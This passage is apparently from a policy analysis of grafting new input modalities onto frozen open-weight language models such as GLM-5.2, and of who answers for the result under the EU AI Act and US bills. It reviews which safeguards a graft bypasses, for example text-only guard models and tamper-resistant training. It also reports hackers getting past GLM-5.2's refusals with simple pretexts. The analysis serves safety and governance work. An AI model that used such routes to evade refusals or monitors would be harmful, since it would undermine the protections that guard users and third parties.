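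An added encoder is not among the eight, and the architecture trigger applies to developers who change their own models. When Baseten attached an encoder to GLM-5.3, Z.ai had changed nothing, so it had no reason under this rule to test again. Tse and colleagues want companies that adapt models, which would include Baseten, to have their own internal safeguards, but they consider it unsettled who is responsible for harmful modifications.

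The gap would be easy to close, because the principle behind the framework already covers grafts. Tse and colleagues tell developers to pay particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, which determine whether someone can cause a given harm. For a task that depends on reading a screen or a photograph, perception may be the bottleneck. Adding "new inputs and outputs" to the list of interventions would make developers test for it. A further trigger could require them to reassess the model when someone publishes a much better encoder, even though the language model has not changed.

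### How each option affects a graft

Most safeguards for open-weight models are meant to prevent or withstand changes to the weights, but grafting a new modality onto a frozen language model leaves its weights unchanged.

| Option | Does it hinder a frozen graft? |
|---|---|
| Delaying the weights | Only until their release |
| Hosted access for text | Yes, for as long as the weights stay private |
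| Testing a graft before release | No, but the result can change the release decision |
| Filtering the training data | No, but it limits what the graft knows |
| Tamper-resistant training | No |
| Licence terms | Only for builders who obey them |
| Action by hosting sites | Makes a graft harder to find |

While GLM-5.3 was only a hosted service, its customers couldn't attach an encoder, though they could still give it another model's description of a picture. Giving the weights to approved users offers less protection than hosting, because any of them could train a connector and a single leak would make the weights permanently public. But Casper and colleagues note that staged access lets the developer observe unexpected uses and change its plans.

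Of the options here, only a graft test shows before release what an encoder would add. Z.ai is unusually well placed to run one because it already has an image encoder, CogViT, which it trained for GLM-5V-Turbo partly on about 8 billion image-text pairs. It could attach CogViT to its next text-only model before publishing the weights. If CogViT is better than the encoders that outsiders can download, the test would also suggest what later grafts might achieve.

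Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up better than the other safeguards when someone adds a new modality, because a connector can't restore knowledge that the language model never had. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. One filter took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to last better when it covers an entire scientific or engineering field than when it targets niche topics or behaviours such as toxicity. It didn't work in one case, gpt-oss.

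Users can get around some of this protection with an image encoder by supplying the missing knowledge as pictures. The encoder was also trained on its own data, which the language model's developer never filtered. Companies that publish encoders could filter that data, for instance by removing people's names from captions so that a grafted model can't identify them. But older encoders would remain available, so filtering would mainly affect future improvements.

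Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive further training. Existing methods are fragile, and Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke the safeguards. Even a perfect method wouldn't prevent a frozen graft, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Tamper-resistant training could still help builders who go on to train the language model on images, since that training can destroy refusals by accident.

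Some researchers are trying to confine selected abilities to separate modules during training, so that a developer can leave those modules out of a release. So far they have demonstrated this only with small models. A vision encoder is already a separate module, and the 2026 grafts show that leaving out a module achieves little if another company publishes a substitute.

Encryption could have a stronger effect. In one proposal, a processor would run or modify a model only after an authorised decryption step, which could stop a builder from training a connector. Nobody has demonstrated this for the largest models, and requiring authorisation would remove much of what makes open weights useful.

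Developers can also supply a guard model, a separate program that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. Anyone who runs the weights can switch it off, but it helps businesses that want to prevent accidents. A guard that reads only text will miss a harmful request inside a picture, so someone who adds image input has to replace the part that checks prompts. The part that checks answers can stay, since the model still answers in text.

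How well licence terms work depends on who the builder is. GLM-5.3's licence is nearly the same as the MIT licence and explicitly allows modified versions. According to noze, its one added condition is that companies that sell access to models, and whose revenue with affiliates exceeds $10 billion over twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Baseten's revenue is far below that threshold. Z.ai could extend the review to anyone who publishes a graft. A company with customers and a reputation would probably comply, but an anonymous developer would have little reason to. Tse and colleagues also note that restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions under new terms.

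Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a graft or restrict its download. They would find complete packages easily, because a frozen graft contains the original weights unchanged, including any hidden watermark. A connector shared separately is harder to control, because the file is small enough to post almost anywhere. Companies that rent out processors or run models for others may have more influence, because few people own the hardware to run a model of GLM-5.3's size. These companies could identify their customers and watch for misuse, though customers would lose some privacy.

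### The case for free grafting

The best argument for letting anyone add inputs is that large developers have little reason to support some kinds of data. Few companies will train a frontier model to read sleep recordings, galaxy images or the output of a rare laboratory instrument. A small research group can connect an encoder for such data without permission, and a hospital can run the result on its own machines so that patients' recordings stay on site. Tse and colleagues also list offline use and support for neglected languages among the benefits of open weights. Adding speech input could bring both benefits to people with poor internet access who find it hard to read or type.

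Blind people could have a model describe their mail or their kitchen without sending photographs to a company. This requires an open-weight model that accepts images, though not necessarily one made by adding vision to an existing language model.

Researchers also benefit. Lee and colleagues needed access to the vectors in every layer to trace where GLM-5.2 recognises a dog. Grafts onto a frozen language model also make good experiments, because any change in behaviour must come from the new input or the software around it.

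Independence from a few providers has practical value too. In July 2026 Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems that involved OpenAI's models. Axios reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2 after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests for help. Z.ai similarly argues that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed providers, the journalists Baptista and Chen report.

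The benefits of grafts vary by modality. If image grafts add little danger because GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 already accept images, they also add little benefit for the same reason. The case for grafts is much stronger for sensor data, where a graft may be the only way to connect the signal to a capable language model.

### The case for restraint

The main argument for holding back a modality is that nobody can stop people from misusing it after release. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers got past GLM-5.2's refusals with pretexts as simple as wanting to protect their company from an attack. OpenAI would probably detect and ban hackers who tried this on ChatGPT.

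Open models help defenders too, but an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them and can't yet fully trust AI tools to help. Zhang cites early polling in which experts tended to think attackers would have the advantage in the short term.

Three days after the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would significantly accelerate the threat. OpenAI has an interest in this view because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. DeepLearning.AI suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks in a test by the US and British safety institutes. The best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. But GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, so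 Kimi K3's result is poor evidence that GLM-5.3 is harmless.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns text and code. It supports caution about publishing a powerful language model, with or without image input, but gives little reason to worry about a connector for a model that is already public. Holding back a particular input makes more sense when no open model accepts it and a text description can't replace it. The first person to publish a good connector for such an input makes an irreversible decision, much as the language model's developer did. Before publishing, a cautious builder could test whether the combined model refuses harmful requests and share it with a few specialists.

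Holding back a modality is voluntary, and competition discourages it. Governments have recognised limits on releasing weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang notes that governments have no clear mechanism for deciding when to impose such limits.

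## Who answers for a grafted model under current and proposed rules

At least five parties have a hand in a graft that reaches a customer. For Baseten's GLM-5.2, they are:

| Role | Party | Licence for its part |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Z.ai | MIT |
| Developer of the encoder | Moonshot | Modified MIT |
| Trainer of the connector | Baseten | MIT |
| Host | Hugging Face for downloads, Baseten for rented copies | – |
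| User | For example, an insurer that has the model assess photographs of damaged cars | – |

Baseten states on its model card that neither Z.ai nor Moonshot was involved in the graft and asks people not to send those companies complaints about it. Both companies' licences already allowed anyone to make such a graft.

Baseten labels the package as MIT, but the parts it redistributes keep their original terms. Licensing is more awkward for *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, which combines an MIT-licensed language model with an encoder subject to Google's terms for Gemma 4, and autotrust makes the user responsible for complying with both.

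The DeepSeek grafts also use Moonshot's encoders. The encoder in umans-ai's graft comes from Kimi K3, whose licence sets a revenue threshold for companies that sell access. If this condition covers the encoder alone, the threshold would apply to the whole graft because of one small component.

Licences set out what people may do with the files. Regulation determines who must document and test the model, and liability law determines who pays for damage.

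### The European one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules. They don't bind the courts and don't cover liability.

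Z.ai is the provider of GLM-5.2 even though it is based outside the EU. Hugging Face is not the provider, because a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider. The Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a connector may have no duties under it. Baseten is very unlikely to count as a hobbyist because it sells hosting.

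The Act doesn't specify when a downstream modifier, someone who changes another party's model, becomes the provider of the result. According to the guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission compares the computing used for the modification with the computing used to train the original:

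$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}.$$

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations, the level above which the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced. Otherwise it is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, the Commission's indicative minimum for a general-purpose model.

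a480's connector for DeepSeek V4 Flash took about $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations by the earlier estimate. The first row below again assumes ten trillion training tokens for the original.

| Threshold | Operations | How many times the connector's computing |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the original's training | $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ | about 24,000 |
| Substitute for a model with systemic risk | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | about 300,000 |
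| Substitute for other models | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | about 3,000 |

No plausible error in the estimate would change the outcome, and retraining the whole language model usually wouldn't either. The fully retrained vision version of gpt-oss-20b took about $8.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, a quarter of the lowest threshold. Training it on 380 billion tokens would have taken more than a third of the original model's computing only if OpenAI had trained the original on fewer than 1.14 trillion tokens. The Commission expects few current modifications to meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

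Whether the encoder's original training counts could matter more than the arithmetic. Under the guidelines, when someone builds a model by integrating existing weights, the computing used to train those weights counts towards the new model's total. An encoder consists of existing weights. Training one with 466 million parameters, like Moonshot's, would reach the lowest threshold after about 12 trillion image patches, which is conceivable given that Kimi K2.5's joint training used 15 trillion tokens. But the one-third test concerns the computing used for the modification, and a480 only downloaded the encoder. Leaving out Moonshot's training is probably the better reading, though the Commission doesn't discuss such a case.

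### Whether a new kind of input is a significant change

The amount of computing used is only an indication of whether a modification is significant, so one that uses little could still qualify. Orrick, a law firm, reads the guidelines this way in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission states more categorically in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original model's computing. A builder below that threshold would conclude from the FAQ that they are not a provider, but the full guidelines leave the question open.

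Adding image input could reasonably qualify as a significant change. The Commission borrows its reasoning from EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after changes to its "original performance, purpose or type". A model that can read a screen can serve purposes that a text-only model cannot. The guidelines also list input and output modalities among the facts that may bear on a model's capabilities.

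The European Commission's definition of a general-purpose model depends on whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A graft like Baseten's changes only the model's input. The Commission also says, in a separate set of answers, that a model can be general enough within a single modality, such as text. GLM-5.2 therefore didn't need image input to count as general, and adding it doesn't obviously make the model more so.

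That leaves capabilities, where the size of the change should matter. The GLM-5.2 graft's modest gains on BLINK would be hard to call significant for a model of its overall ability. An encoder that let a strong language model interpret data no other open model could read would much more plausibly count as a significant change, even if the connector cost only a few hundred dollars.

### What the original developer has to foresee

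If Baseten isn't the provider of the modified model, Z.ai may have to answer for it. Orrick concludes that below the threshold, responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, even if it had no part in the modification. The firm sees an exception when the modifier markets the result under its own name or trademark. Baseten's package is borderline because it appears in Baseten's repository but carries the name GLM-5.2-Vision.

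Orrick advises original providers to write reporting duties, audit rights and compensation for fines into their contracts. This works for a commercial licence, but Z.ai can't do it for GLM-5.2, because neither the MIT licence nor the AI Act requires modifiers to inform the original provider.

For models with systemic risk, the Commission shifts duties to whoever makes a large modification because, it argues, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how that modification will change the risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee smaller modifications, although the Commission doesn't say so. After the grafts of 2026, a developer of a leading text-only model can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee someone adding image input.

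Predicting how the graft will behave is harder. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far fine-tuning might change a model, and they doubted that one would appear soon. A developer can instead build a graft and test it before release.

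These obligations bind Z.ai only if GLM-5.2 is classed as a model with systemic risk. With 40 billion active parameters and six operations per parameter and token, pre-training alone would reach the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations after about 42 trillion tokens. Later training and the generation of private synthetic data also count toward the total, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. If GLM-5.2 is not in this class, the EU's rules for models don't require anyone to check whether the grafted model still refuses harmful requests.

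### What a modifier would owe

Becoming a provider sounds more onerous than it usually is, because the duties cover only the modification.

| Situation | The modifier's duties under the rules for models |
|---|---|
| No significant change | None |
| Significant change, no systemic risk, free and open-source licence | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, both for the added data only |
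| The same, but with a more restrictive licence | Also documentation of the modification and, for a company outside the EU, a representative there |
| Significant change to a model with systemic risk | All of these, plus notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting against cyberattacks |

The second row would require a summary of the image conversations used to train Baseten's October connector. The summary would be useful to copyright holders but would contain no information about refusals.

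A mixed licence could move a graft into the third row. The Commission doesn't accept a licence as free and open-source if it requires a separate commercial licence for some uses or restricts use above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's revenue condition looks similar, so a graft that uses its encoder might lose the exemption even if everything else is freely licensed. The Commission does accept proportionate safety restrictions. GLM-5.3's security review for very large companies is hard to classify, because its purpose is safety but revenue triggers it.

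The Act's duties in the last row were designed for the largest AI companies and would be out of proportion for a small builder who spent $2,000 on a connector. Some of these duties would achieve little, since securing a model against theft is pointless if anyone can download it.

Different rules apply to the insurer, which uses the model inside a product. The AI Act regulates such products as AI systems and imposes the strictest duties on high-risk uses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a third party whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider. A new input can matter here even if adding it took little computing, because it might let the model sort people by their faces or judge their emotions from their voices. A text-only model can't do either, and biometric uses are among those the Act treats as high-risk.

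Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance from May 2026 on classifying such systems. Under the draft, if a company presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. A company that sells a general assistant built on a grafted model would therefore have to rule out biometric uses in its documentation or accept the stricter duties.

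### Enforcement up to December 2026

The text of the one-third test seems unchanged. Mayer Brown gives two conflicting 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the same threshold as the July 2025 text.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for AI systems with high-risk uses, including biometric ones, to December 2027. The Commission's powers over model providers began on schedule on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

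The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to talk with providers before using its formal powers. It also reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. Under the code, signatories update their documentation when a model changes, but Z.ai could not document a connector it didn't know about.

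The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, this could end official distribution in the EU but couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded. Small builders are unlikely to attract much attention from the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

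### State laws and federal bills in the United States

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on the most powerful models as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. GLM-5.2 would pass that threshold only if it were pre-trained on more than 400 trillion tokens, so it is almost certainly outside both laws. Adding a connector takes far too little computing to change that.

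Three major bills were pending in Congress in early December 2026. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to treating a new modality as a reason for new duties. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its weights or "adding a new feature", if the change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Image input could well be such a feature. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, frontier developers would have publication duties before or when they deploy a substantially modified model.

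It is unclear whether an outside builder would count as a frontier developer. The bill reserves that term for those who have trained a frontier model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting both the original training run and later modifications. A broad reading would cover anyone who attaches a connector to a large enough open model, because the original developer's computing would count toward the builder's total. A narrow reading would exempt builders who trained only the connector. The narrow reading fits the word "trained" better, but it would leave outside grafts unregulated.

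Some duties, including an annual audit, would apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. On either reading, that would exclude most graft builders. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days after the bill became law to set criteria for substantial modifications, so the treatment of new inputs could depend more on those criteria than on the bill.

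Under the bill, the addition of a part by someone else would not by itself relieve the original developer of responsibility. The bill counts making a model available for modification or for combination with other software as deployment. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". In a graft, the language model does the reasoning and writes the answer, so its developer could rarely rely on this exception.

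Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the new version the least prescriptive of three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Its effect on grafts would depend largely on whether approval of a text-only model also covered versions with other inputs. Even if each version needed its own approval, a builder outside the country could still publish a connector without applying.

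The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. With a grafted model, a court would first have to decide whose model had acted. In Baseten's graft onto Z.ai's model, for example, the answers come from layers that Baseten did not train, but Z.ai wrote none of the connector's training data.

### Computing, capability or modality as the trigger

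The amount of computing used in training is a useful legal test because a builder can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to agree on a benchmark. The Commission set the threshold as a share of the computing used to train the original model because it wanted to treat models of different sizes equally, and the same change takes more computing on a larger model. But this makes the test least sensitive to grafts onto the largest models.

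Measuring what changed in the model's behaviour is more direct. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing capability profiles, which score a model in several broad areas. With $C_o$ for the original's profile and $C_a$ for the altered model's, the distance is

$$d(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert C_{o,i} - C_{a,i} \rvert.$$

A regulator would treat the altered model as new if the distance exceeded a set limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't specify the limit because they consider it a policy choice. They prefer adding up the differences to taking the largest one because successive changes in the same direction then accumulate, so a builder couldn't stay below the limit by making many small modifications.

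For a frozen graft, the result depends on what the profile includes. The four areas in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* are attention, comprehension, abstraction and reasoning, and none is specific to vision or hearing. If testers measured these areas with text alone, a frozen graft would give the same answers as the original, apart from random variation, and the distance would be about zero. A profile with an area for perception would register the change, but a limit on that area would create odd boundaries. Images added 9 points for GLM-5.2 on the single-image BLINK tasks and 15 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, so a limit of 12 points would treat the two grafts differently even though the same team built both with nearly the same method.

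It is also debatable whether a frozen graft alters the model at all. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations as a modification, because it only changes the model's input. The same reasoning could apply to a connector. However, the published package contains millions of newly trained parameters and accepts requests that the original model could not. When deciding whether old safety tests still apply, it makes more sense to consider the whole package than the frozen model alone.

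A rule based on added modalities would be the easiest to apply, because anyone can see from a model card whether a model accepts images. It would also cover exactly the inputs that the original developer's tests don't. But it would ignore quality and context. 0xSero's unfinished connector would trigger the rule just as a good one would, and so would a graft that adds nothing to what Kimi K3 already offers. Someone who passed image descriptions from a separate vision model to GLM-5.2 would have no obligations under the rule, because they wouldn't have modified the model.

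The table compares how the three triggers would treat four kinds of modification.

| Modification | A third of the computing | Capability profile measured with text | Added modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen image graft | No | No | Yes |
| Retraining the whole model on images | Rarely | Possibly | Yes |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | No | Hardly, if abilities stay the same | No |
| Very long further training on text | Yes | Probably | No |

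None of the three reliably detects the removal of refusals. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that later work extend the profile to propensities (what a model tends to do), because a model's risk can change while its capabilities stay the same.

The best approach would probably combine a small duty for anyone who publishes a connector that adds a modality with heavier duties only for grafts that add substantial marginal risk. The small duty could include stating which inputs they tested and running the inexpensive paired refusal test described earlier. The connector's trainer is the natural party to bear it, because only the trainer knows both what data the connector learned from and which models it fits. Anonymous builders would ignore such a rule, but hosting sites could ask for the statement before they list a graft.
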